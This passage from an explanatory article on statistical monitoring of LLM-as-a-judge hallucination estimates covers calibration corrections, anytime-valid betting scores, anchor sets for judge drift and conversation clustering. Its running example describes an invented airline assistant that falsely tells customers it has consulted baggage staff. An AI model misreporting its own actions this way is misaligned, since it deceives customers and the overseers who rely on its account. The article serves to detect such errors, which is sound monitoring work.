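With λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the value of λ that minimises the margin of error. This value is the difference between the hallucination rates among flagged and passed conversations, multiplied by the fraction of all sampled conversations that are in the large sample. For the airline, the two rates are 40% and 0.9%, so λ is about 0.39 × 10,000 ÷ 11,000, or 0.36. The estimate for the unusual sample is 4.6 − 0.36, or about 4.2%.

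### New labels and old labels

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the Rogan-Gladen correction has a larger margin of error than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ does at least as well as either. In their simulations, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%. With only 20 labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimates were noticeably biased.

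Their test on real data used Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a random 10% of the human votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. But 10% was only 41 to 49 votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide. The judges were so inaccurate that they seem to have added little or no precision to the estimate.

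Lee and colleagues nevertheless recommend Rogan-Gladen, because they are concerned with calibration samples that no longer match the traffic. In one simulation, they kept the judge's error rates fixed and varied the true rate in the calibration sample. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, while prediction-powered inference and the other methods they compared did not. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

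Either recommendation can make sense for the invented airline, depending on how old its labels are. In the table's example, the judge reads 10,000 conversations and people have labelled a random 1,000. The last two columns show each method's estimate if the team keeps using labels from before a change.

| Method | Margin with new labels | Estimate when familiar errors double (true rate 8%) | Estimate when the new pattern appears (true rate 7%) |
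|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.2 points | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.0 points | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.5 points | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| PPI++ | 1.0 point | 5.1% | 4.1% |

With new labels, PPI++ is the best choice, although the gain over human labels alone is modest. The judge is worth about 360 extra labels here, and would be worth about 1,200 if its specificity were 99%. With old labels, Rogan-Gladen correctly measures a rise in familiar errors, while PPI++ misses most of it. No method detects the new pattern from old labels. A team that can collect 100 human labels a week should spread them over time, since 5,000 labels from January cannot reveal an error that first appeared in June. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to this kind of continuous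 checking.

When labels are scarce, a team can accept a little bias in return for a steadier estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) chooses the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make all the observed labels most probable. It restricts the judge's two error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible, which prevents a small sample from producing absurd values. On sets of toxic comments and unsafe responses, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Applying it separately to groups of outputs, sorted by the judge's confidence, reduced the error by up to about 30%.

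These gains are smaller than they sound, because a 30% lower mean squared error means the typical error is only about 16% smaller. The ranges also come from the calibration sample, so they would not help with a pattern that appeared later. Shen and colleagues confirm that when failures are rare, a wrong assumption about false alarms biases the estimate more than an equally wrong assumption about missed failures. By their formula, the bias is 24 times as large at a 4% failure rate.

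### Reusing one calibration sample for a new model

The team may be especially tempted to reuse old labels when the airline replaces the model behind its assistant. The judge and its prompt stay the same, so the team might assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity do too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that assumption by comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with two other models as judges.

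In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows each method's estimate of this lead, in percentage points.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared calibration sample | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, a sample for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, a sample for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

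With the shared sample, the correction made the error much worse, and the true value lay well outside its 95% intervals. Both judges were far better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Separate samples removed the false confidence, but with Mistral Large the Rogan-Gladen interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8, too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right direction but put the lead at about three times its true size.

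The judges did unusually badly on Gemma's biology answers. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is also the denominator of the correction. It was only 0.09 and 0.18 on those answers, compared with 0.75 for the invented airline's judge. Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any mismatch between the models. In mathematics, the judges were better, and their quality did not clearly differ between the two models. The shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero, even though the models were practically tied.

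Fiedler shows that when PPI++ uses labels from one model's outputs to correct another model's rate, the only value of λ that removes the bias turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen correction. A monitoring team therefore has to either label outputs from each model or assume that the judge has the same error rates for every model.

A good judge can also mislead when hallucinations are rare. Suppose the airline's new model hallucinates in 4% of conversations, like the old one, but writes more clearly, so the judge now passes 97% of its hallucination-free conversations instead of 95%. The apparent rate falls to 6.1%, and correcting it with the old calibration sample gives 1.4%. The team would wrongly conclude that the new model had removed almost two thirds of the hallucinations.

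Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality for each model and the difference between models, with confidence intervals. These checks require labels for each model, so sharing a sample reduces labeling by less. Finding no clear difference is also only weak evidence that the judge's quality is the same for both models. With 500 labels from the airline's new model and 1,000 from the old one, the team would have only about an even chance of detecting the two-point change in specificity.

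### An ordering agent whose quality gate flagged nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared a company's own judge with thorough human review. The agent being judged, made by Lumivate, takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. It searches the menu, changes the customer's cart and places the order after the customer confirms. The researchers generated conversations of five to nine customer turns, and people read the full transcripts and tool calls. They recorded a problem as a pattern only if it recurred.

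In the first batch, people found nine patterns, and the automatic checks had caught two of them, or 22%. With so few patterns, the 95% interval runs from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 separate defects. The quality gate, which automatically decides whether a conversation passes, flagged none of them, so the upper limit of the interval is 14%. A third batch brought the total to 30 patterns.

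The judge scored each conversation on the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. Half of the 30 patterns fit none of these categories. Eight of these concerned keeping track of the order, such as items in the cart that the customer had not asked for. The others involved safeguards such as the confirmation step, recovery from a misunderstanding, or safety. In one scenario, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling the cart and then asked to confirm the order anyway. The judge recorded the problem under brand voice because it had no safety category.

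The judge could also write a free-text note about a suspected bug, and it did so in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the confirmation step or the cart, and the judge scored 113 of them under brand voice. None made the gate fail, because nobody had connected the gate to the scores or the notes. The gate failed only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121 times, always because the agent had not replied.

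Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often noticed the defects but that the categories and the gate discarded what it had found. The evidence that the gate was disconnected is strong, since it comes directly from the logs. It is less clear how many of the judge's notes were right. The judge wrote a note in 57% of conversations, but when two people independently labelled 80 conversations from the same programme, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Many notes may therefore have been false alarms, and the researchers did not measure the judge's specificity. They propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate, but have not yet tested how much either change would help.

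The human reviewers also missed defects. The two labellers agreed on 72 of the 80 conversations, but in seven of the eight disagreements, one had caught a real defect that the other had missed. Only one analyst had reviewed the batch with the 23 defects, so the true number may be higher.

The study covers one agent at one company, and the researchers work there. They generated the conversations and deliberately included many difficult scenarios, so the gate might catch a larger share of defects in real traffic. Some of the defects are hallucinations, such as a made-up statistic or a wrong total, but many are other failures, such as replying in the wrong language or not placing a confirmed order. The 22% is therefore not an estimate of the share of hallucinations a typical judge catches.

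The result for the Rogan-Gladen correction applies more widely. If a gate flags nothing, the apparent rate is zero and the formula becomes:

true rate = (specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When a judge that is better than guessing flags nothing, the corrected rate is zero or negative, however many defects people find. Assuming a different sensitivity can't make it positive, so the team has to estimate the rate from human labels. At the invented airline, the team should also investigate a report of zero flags. Its judge wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations, so a sample of 1,000 should produce about 50 flags even if the assistant made no mistakes. If there are none, the judge has changed or its verdicts are no longer reaching the team.

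## Telling a real change from noise or a changed judge

The invented airline's judge normally flags 8% of conversations. If it flags 12% of the next few hundred, the assistant may be making more mistakes, the judge may have become stricter, or the increase may be due to chance. The team should rule out chance first, because investigating the assistant or the judge takes time.

### Why repeated testing produces false alarms

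A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team chooses the sample size in advance and tests only once. A dashboard repeats the test, so even if the airline's flag rate never changed, a separate 5% test each week would produce at least one false alarm in 93% of years (1 − 0.95⁵²). The team could divide the 5% among the year's 52 tests, but each test would then require much stronger evidence, so a small lasting rise might never trigger an alarm in any single week.

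Testing all the data so far after each new conversation also causes false alarms. The observed rate fluctuates around 8%, and a team that keeps testing is likely to find it significantly higher at some point just by chance. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, describe this problem in A/B tests, where companies compare two versions of a product and watch the results on a dashboard. They call ordinary p-values "wholly unreliable" for people who make decisions that way.

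Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, measured how often repeated testing produces false positives in simulated surveys about pairs of political candidates. The simulated voters chose at random, so any effect a test found was false. The researchers ran a test at the 5% significance level after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. By the end, the test had found an effect in about 35% of the 1,000 simulations. A test that allows for continuous checking found one in fewer than 5%.

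### A score that the team can check at any time

This kind of test works like a series of bets. The airline's team starts with a score of 1 and bets against the claim that the flag rate is still 8% or lower. It multiplies the score by 1.46 each time the judge flags a conversation and by 0.96 each time the judge passes one. If the score reaches 20, the team raises the alarm.

At a flag rate of 8%, the bets are fair:

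average multiplier = 0.08 × 1.46 + 0.92 × 0.96 = 1.00

The score therefore does not grow on average. Jean Ville showed in 1939 how this limits the chance of a false alarm. As *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains, the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one in two. Likewise, the chance of ever multiplying it by 20 is at most one in 20.

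If the team stops as soon as the score reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the monitor's whole life, however often the team looks. Because the bets are fair, the average final score cannot exceed 1. If more than 5% of runs reached 20, those runs alone would push the average above 1. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey of these methods, describes this limit on false alarms as "quite tight" in practice, so the team gives up little by relying on it.

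If the flag rate rises to 12%, the score tends to grow. Because the team multiplies the score, logarithms give the typical speed:

average growth in ln(score) = 0.12 × ln(1.46) + 0.88 × ln(0.96) = 0.00949 per conversation

conversations needed = ln(20) ÷ 0.00949 ≈ 316

With a sample of 1,000 conversations a week, that takes a little over two days. Half of the alarms would come within about 250 conversations, but a few would take more than 800.

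Being able to check the results at any time makes a test less likely to detect a real change from the same amount of data. An ordinary test of 324 conversations, planned in advance, would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 12%. The betting score would have reached 20 by then in somewhat over 60% of cases, although testing could continue in the others. Molitor and colleagues found a similar loss when they reanalysed a survey of 18,021 Europeans about asylum seekers. Ordinary 95% intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, while intervals that allow for continuous checking did so for 20.

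The multipliers also determine which rises the score can detect. With 1.46 and 0.96, the score tends to grow only when the flag rate is above about 9.7%, so it would detect a rise to 9% only about a quarter of the time. For the same reason, if the team estimates the normal rate at 8% when it is really 9%, the chance of a false alarm is about one in four. The team should therefore estimate the normal rate from several weeks of data, because one week's 1,000 conversations give a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points.

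The flag rate may also vary within the week. If the judge usually flags more conversations on Mondays, the score may climb every Monday. Shuffling each week's sample before calculating the score largely removes this problem, but then the team has to wait until the week ends to calculate it.

### Restarting the score after a quiet period

At a flag rate of 8%, the average score stays at 1 only because a few runs reach high values by chance. The typical score shrinks to about 0.0007 after 1,000 conversations. If the flag rate then rises to 12%, the score needs about 1,080 more conversations to reach 20, compared with 316 if it had started from 1. A monitor that had run for a year without a rise in the flag rate would take far longer.

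Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet at every observation and adding up all the scores. For the invented airline, the rule would be:

new total = multiplier × (old total + 1)

At 8%, each bet is worth 1 on average, so after 1,000 conversations the total averages 1,000. If the team sets the alarm at 10,000, false alarms will therefore come at least 10,000 conversations, or ten weeks, apart on average. When the rate rises to 12%, the bet that starts at that moment needs about 1,000 conversations to reach 10,000 on its own. The other bets can only speed up the alarm, so the average delay is at most about a week, however long the rate had stayed at 8%.

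This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one because a false alarm will come eventually, but that is usually an acceptable trade-off for a monitor that runs for years. Shin and colleagues applied their method to the point margin of each Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game from 2010 to 2018. They allowed at most one false alarm per 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons. The method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

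### Changes confined to one slice

An overall average can hide a serious problem in one slice. In the earlier invented example, a misread policy page raised the weekly flags on refunds from 8 to 23 in 100 conversations, and the total from 80 to 95 in 1,000. Suppose the team starts one betting score for refunds and another for all conversations at the beginning of that week. By the end, the scores are:

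refunds: 1.46²³ × 0.96⁷⁷ ≈ 260

all conversations: 1.46⁹⁵ × 0.96⁹⁰⁵ ≈ 0.4

The refund score is far above 20, while the overall score is lower than when it started.

Each extra score adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten topics, the team can keep the total chance at 5% by raising the alarm level from 20 to 200, which the refund score still passes. But detecting a rise from 8% to 12% in one topic would then take about 560 conversations on that topic, or more than five weeks at 100 a week. The team should choose slices where an error would matter and take extra samples from the small ones. For a monitor with many slices, Molitor and colleagues point to e-BH, a procedure that limits the expected share of alarms that are false, even when the slices rise and fall together.

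Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* simulated a drop in one aspect of answer quality on one topic and had an expensive judge score a random share of the answers. A monitor that pooled all topics missed the drop in every run, even when the judge scored 30% of answers. A monitor that tracked each topic separately caught it in half the runs when the judge scored 20% of answers, and in 72% when it scored 30%.

The affected requests may be related by which server handled them rather than by what customers asked. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that a bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers on August 5, 2025, which degraded the responses. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. After one request went to a wrong server, the user's next message was likely to go there too, so some people had repeated problems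 while others saw none. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously on production systems.

Suppose a similar fault sent 0.8% of the invented airline's conversations to a server that produced a hallucination in half of them. The overall hallucination rate would rise only from 4.0% to 4.4%. A weekly sample of 1,000 would include about eight of these conversations, and about four of those would contain a hallucination. Anyone who grouped the results by server would notice the problem, so it's worth recording which server produced each answer.

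### A changed judge looks like a changed product

Even when chance is an unlikely explanation, the fault may lie with the judge. Suppose the airline's assistant still hallucinates in 4% of conversations, but the company that supplies the judge model updates it, and specificity falls from 95% to 91%. The apparent rate becomes:

0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.09 = 11.8%

The betting score will soon trigger an alarm. If the team corrects the apparent rate with its old calibration sample, it will conclude that the true rate has risen from 4% to 9.1%. It might then withdraw a version of the assistant that has nothing wrong with it.

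Suppliers seem to change models without telling users. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, which are addresses where customers send requests to a particular model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probability the model assigned to various first words or characters of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes. None were at the 19 OpenAI endpoints, and 34 involved open-weight models, whose developers publish the models' internal numbers. The companies they asked did not confirm specific changes, though one said it makes changes regularly.

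Hourly checks of this kind would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at the price of GPT-4.1. In tests, the method detected very small modifications to a model. However, only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many suppliers, provided the necessary probabilities. The method can't show whether a change affects the judge's verdicts, so a team would use it mainly to decide when to test the judge.

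A new version of a judge can also be more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although it wrote a specific justification for each, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Zhang and Yang recommend only recalibrating a new judge if it moves all scores up or down but keeps their order, rescoring the items if it ranks them differently, and not using it if it has stopped distinguishing between them.

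### How an anchor set separates the two

An anchor set is a collection of fixed outputs with fixed human labels, which the current judge rescores regularly. The assistant wrote these outputs before monitoring began, so its recent behaviour cannot affect them, and any change in their scores means that the judge has changed.

In Li's design, one set of betting scores monitors the live answers, with a separate score for each combination of topic and quality measure, such as helpfulness. A cheap judge scores every answer, and an expensive one scores a random 30%. After every fifth live answer, the expensive judge also rescores one answer drawn at random from 200 human-scored anchors. The monitor compares the gap between the judge's score and the human score with the original judge's average gap. A second set of betting scores grows when the gap moves away from that average. This set has two betting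 scores for each quality measure, one to detect a more lenient judge and one to detect a harsher judge.

A harsher judge lowers the scores of the live answers too, so both sets of betting scores may raise an alarm, and the live alarm may come first. The monitor therefore waits for a fixed number of further answers, called the guard window, before it attributes the alarm to the product, which Li calls "the system".

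| Alarm on live answers | Alarm on anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| No | Yes | Judge |
| Yes | Before the live alarm, or within the guard window after it | Judge |
| Yes | None by the end of the guard window | System |

If both alarms go off within the window, the verdict is "judge" because the live alarm depends on scores from a judge that has changed. The product may also have become worse, but the team has to recalibrate the judge before it can find out.

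A longer guard window delays a finding that the product has changed, but it does not raise the limit on false findings that the judge has changed. That limit was 10% in Li's tests, and it holds however long the monitor runs.

### How well the method worked

Li tested the method on two public datasets, each with 1,498 human-rated items. HelpSteer2 contains general assistant answers, rated for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. TL;DR contains summaries of online posts, rated for qualities such as accuracy and coverage. Neither dataset has a rating for hallucination. Li ran 60 simulated streams for each condition. Each stream had 1,200 items, and any change came after the 300th.

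In one test, Li replaced the expensive judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash to imitate an unannounced version change. On HelpSteer2, rescoring the anchors detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after 498 items, and the monitor never attributed it to the product. On TL;DR, rescoring detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. With only 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 live items, it detected the change in just 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

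Li acknowledges that the absence of wrong verdicts here is weak evidence that the method can separate the two causes. The live scores respond only to drops in quality, so a more lenient judge could hardly trigger them.

A harder test kept the same judge model but told it to score more strictly. This lowered the scores of the live answers and could set off a false alarm about the product. The table shows how many of 120 runs raised that false alarm.

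| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

With a guard window of 300, the monitor therefore gave the correct verdict in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on TL;DR. The stricter instructions had a larger effect on the summaries, so the anchors reacted sooner. In half of these runs the product had also become worse, and Li still counted "judge" as the correct verdict.

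Li also tested two older methods on the same series of anchor scores. The rolling z-test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, compares the average gap in recent scores with the original average and repeats a 5% test at every new score. The Page-Hinkley detector adds up deviations from the average and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Li set that threshold using 60 other streams that contained no change. These are the results on HelpSteer2.

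| Method | False alarms without a change | Detected the version change | Detected the stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting scores | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page-Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The detection columns appear to leave out runs in which the alarm came before the change, which would explain why the betting scores' detection rate is 97% here rather than 60 of 60. The z-test raised 16 of its 60 alarms before the change. Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but missed almost all of the version changes, except on TL;DR, where it detected 40%.

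The full arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every live answer. The cheap judge accounted for 12.5 percentage points of this, the expensive judge's live scores for about 30, and the anchors for 20. With the guard window of 300, the cost rose to 68–71% on HelpSteer2. A version that cost 21% missed most of the drops in product quality. These figures cover only the use of the models, at about $0.0016 per call to the expensive judge, and exclude paying people to label the anchors.

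Every change in the tests came after only 300 items, so the tests do not show how quickly the method would react to a change after a quiet year, when its bets may have become very cautious.

### Adapting anchors to hallucination

Because a hallucination judge usually gives a yes-or-no verdict, the average gap can hide a serious change. Suppose the invented airline has 100 anchors with a hallucination and 100 without. A new version of the judge misses five more of the hallucinations and wrongly flags five more of the anchors without one. These changes cancel out in the average gap. But conversations without hallucinations are far more common in live traffic, so the apparent hallucination rate rises from 8% to 12.6%. The team can detect such a change by keeping separate betting scores for the two groups of anchors.

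Li's results suggest that a monitor tracking only average correctness could realistically miss a change in the judge. When the judge's version changed, the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 moved by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet 30% of the answers received a different correctness score. The alarm probably came from other measures, such as helpfulness or verbosity.

The guard window may also be too short to catch small changes in a hallucination judge. In the invented case where specificity falls from 95% to 91%, the live alarm takes about 316 conversations to go off. Detecting the change with the anchors would take about 218 rescored sound answers, even with well-chosen multipliers. At one rescoring for every five live conversations, that is about 1,090 conversations. A guard window of 300 would therefore usually close too early, and the monitor would wrongly attribute the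 change to the assistant.

The team can rescore the whole anchor set as soon as the live alarm goes off. With 200 sound anchors, flags would rise from about 10 to about 18. The team could also run the current judge on 1,000 stored conversations from the month before. If it flagged 80 of them then and flags about 118 now, the judge has changed. This second check needs no human labels, but the team would need them to tell whether the new verdicts are better or worse. Judges do not always repeat their verdicts, so the team should also measure how many change when it runs the same judge twice.

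Anchors should resemble the live traffic. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was clearly stricter than Gemma 3 on their anchors, half of which they had selected as clearly sound or flawed. On ordinary proposals, the difference was about a third as large and could have been due to chance. Each anchor also needs its own stored copy of the policy pages, so that a change in policy is not mistaken for a change in the judge.

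If the judge has changed, the team needs a new calibration sample and a new normal flag rate. If it hasn't, the team can start looking for the cause in the assistant, its documents or its traffic.

### What fixed anchors cannot show

An unchanged judge will keep labelling the anchors the same way, even if it cannot detect a new kind of error in the live traffic. Neither alarm will go off, and the verdict will be "none". Monitoring would therefore miss the new pattern described earlier, of which the invented airline's judge caught only a tenth.

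*Who Drifted* deals with a judge that changes, but a judge can also stay the same and agree less with people because the conversations have changed. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls this "judge drift" and tests it with ratings of bias, toxicity and personalisation in German and English shopping conversations. Rewriting the judge's prompt in response to recent human ratings restored much of the lost agreement, but no single method or schedule worked best everywhere. The tests also used an immediate human rating for every conversation, which a real operator would not have. After each rewrite, the monitoring team has to rescore the anchors and calibrate again.

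Only fresh human labels can reveal such blind spots. The team can use a betting score for the weekly check of passed conversations too. The new pattern raises the share of these conversations that contain a hallucination from about 0.9% to about 3.8%. If the team multiplies the score by 4 for each hallucination that people find and by 0.97 for each sound conversation, the score would reach the alarm threshold of 20 after about 130 conversations, or about a month at 30 a week.

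*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* tests a monitor that also uses labels from a model. When the questions became harder partway through a test, the monitor kept false alarms below its target of 15%. More accurate model labels gave a tighter estimate of the error rate.

The table shows what the invented airline's team would usually see in each situation.

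| What has changed | Flags on live traffic | Anchors | Fresh human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant makes more errors of a familiar kind | Rise | No change | More hallucinations |
| The judge has become stricter | Rise | More flags | No change in the true rate |
| The judge has become more lenient | Fall | Fewer flags | No change in the true rate |
| The assistant makes a new error that the judge cannot recognise | Little or no change | No change | More hallucinations, mostly in passed conversations |

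## Finding patterns that nobody was looking for

A judge that counts known errors finds only the ones its instructions describe. Suppose the invented airline's judge checks each conversation for three things: contradictions of the policy pages, wrong entry rules, and bookings or refunds that the tool log doesn't show. The assistant then starts telling some customers "I've checked with our baggage team" before quoting the correct allowance, although it has no way to contact that team. The answer agrees with the policy and mentions no booking or refund, so the judge would pass it however many conversations were sampled.

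*When Errors Become Narratives* follows an agent system with tests and checks. Over eight weeks, these prevented none of the system's novel incidents but stopped 87% of them from recurring. The first result is partly true by definition, since a fault that a check had caught would not have become an incident. The 87% is a better guide to what checks can do once somebody has found a fault and written a check for it.

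### From open descriptions to a measured rate

A team can look for unknown errors in a fixed order:

1. An LLM judge reads a random sample of conversations and describes, in its own words, anything in the replies that looks false, unsupported or misleading.
2. People read some of the conversations for which the judge wrote nothing, and add their own descriptions.
3. Software puts similar descriptions into groups.
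4. People read the conversations in each unfamiliar group and confirm, split or reject it.
5. The team writes a definition that a colleague or a judge can apply.
6. The team measures the rate on conversations that played no part in the earlier steps.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used an open-ended judge at OpenAI, meaning one with no list of categories to choose from. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models. GPT-5.4 Thinking then read each answer, gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether anything was wrong, briefly justified it and described the problem. The ranking of the 15 models barely changed when o3 was the judge instead. That is reassuring about the overall verdicts, but it doesn't show that the written descriptions were right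 or that the judge noticed every kind of fault.

At the invented airline, the open-ended judge reads 5,000 conversations and writes a description for 400 of them. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Most describe familiar errors, but a group of 18 describe the assistant claiming to have consulted staff. People read those 18 conversations and find that the claim was false in 12. In four others, a human agent had joined the chat, and in the last two the assistant had only offered to ask someone.

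The team then writes a definition: "The assistant says that it or a colleague has contacted airline staff about this customer, and the log shows no message or transfer before that reply." Offers to ask staff are a separate fault and don't count. In 10,000 new conversations, people confirm 15 cases, or 0.15%. That is about 150 customers a week, with a 95% interval of roughly 80 to 250. This estimate excludes any cases the judge missed.

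To find this pattern by reading alone, at a rate of 0.15%, people would have needed to read about 2,000 conversations to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case. They still need to read conversations, because the judge may be unable to detect a different error that is much more common. Somebody also has to be responsible for reading the descriptions, or they will go unused like the ordering agent's free-text notes.

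### Grouping conversations by meaning

Software can group texts by meaning, even when they share no words. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common method, k-means, then places a chosen number of centres among these lists. It assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned lists, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

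A conversation may cover several subjects, so it helps to have a model summarise each conversation first, and then to group the summaries. If the model summarises what the customer wanted, the groups will be kinds of request, whereas summarising what the assistant got wrong is more likely to produce groups that are kinds of error.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described Clio, a system that Anthropic built to find unanticipated patterns in production traffic. A model extracts chosen attributes from each conversation, such as the task the user set, and leaves out private details. Clio embeds the results and groups them with k-means. A model then reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary. Clio arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy and displays them on a map, which an analyst can colour by, for example, the share of requests that the assistant refused. A run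 on 100,000 conversations, as many as the invented airline handles in a week, cost an estimated $48.81.

Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics to test Clio's groupings. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and did about equally well across languages. This is good evidence that Clio can recover broad topics, at least from tidy artificial conversations. It is much weaker evidence that Clio can find errors, which may show up in a single sentence of a long conversation.

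Anthropic also used Clio to look for problems it had not anticipated, including after it released a model that could operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections. One large group of conversations consisted of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to abuse the service, and removed them. This was misuse by customers rather than hallucination by the model, but it shows that grouping conversations can reveal a pattern that cannot be seen in any one of them.

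Another of Anthropic's uses would apply more directly to hallucination. For each group, Tamkin and colleagues compared the share of conversations that their safety classifiers flagged with the average level of concern that a separate model assigned. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the groups where they disagreed revealed errors in the classifiers, which had been flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The invented airline could compare its usual judge with the open-ended one in the same way. If the open-ended judge describes many problems in a group and the usual judge flags few, that group would be a good place to look for errors that the usual judge can't detect.

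Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare patterns and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Its summarising model can also hallucinate. For privacy, Clio normally discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, which may remove a new error while it is still uncommon. Anthropic dropped that rule for safety investigations and let only a small number of authorised staff see the results.

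### Groups that follow the topic instead of the error

Grouping often produces a list of subjects that doesn't show the team what went wrong. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that embeddings of the prompts alone tend to group failures by topic and mix different kinds of mistake. The table shows how this would hide the staff claims in the invented airline's 400 descriptions.

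| Topic | Descriptions | Claims to have consulted staff |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 90 | 5 |
| Baggage | 80 | 4 |
| Rebooking | 150 | 6 |
| Special assistance | 80 | 3 |
| All topics | 400 | 18 |

If the software groups the descriptions by topic, the staff claims make up no more than 6% of any group. A reader of ten descriptions from each group would see about two staff claims in total, probably in different groups, and might well take them for isolated errors. Grouping by type of error instead puts all 18 staff claims together.

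Huang and colleagues address this by embedding the question together with a description of the error, which GPT-5.2 writes after comparing the wrong answer with the correct one. They group the results with HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters and leaves outliers ungrouped, whereas k-means assigns every text to a cluster. They then use a model to describe what the failures in each cluster have in common. Its prompt includes a few typical failures from the middle of the cluster and others from the edge, each of the latter paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. These pairs help the model avoid describing the pattern too broadly. For example, if an assistant misquotes the allowance for skis but gets surfboards right, "makes mistakes about sports equipment" would be too broad.

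The method was tested on 12 models, with questions that software had generated from five public benchmarks and whose answers it could verify. Live traffic has no answer key, so an operator would have to use the judge's description of the error, and any mistake in that description would affect the grouping. The invented airline can further reduce the topic's influence by telling the judge to leave out names, routes and products. The judge would then give the same description, "claims to have consulted staff", in a conversation about refunds as in one about wheelchairs.

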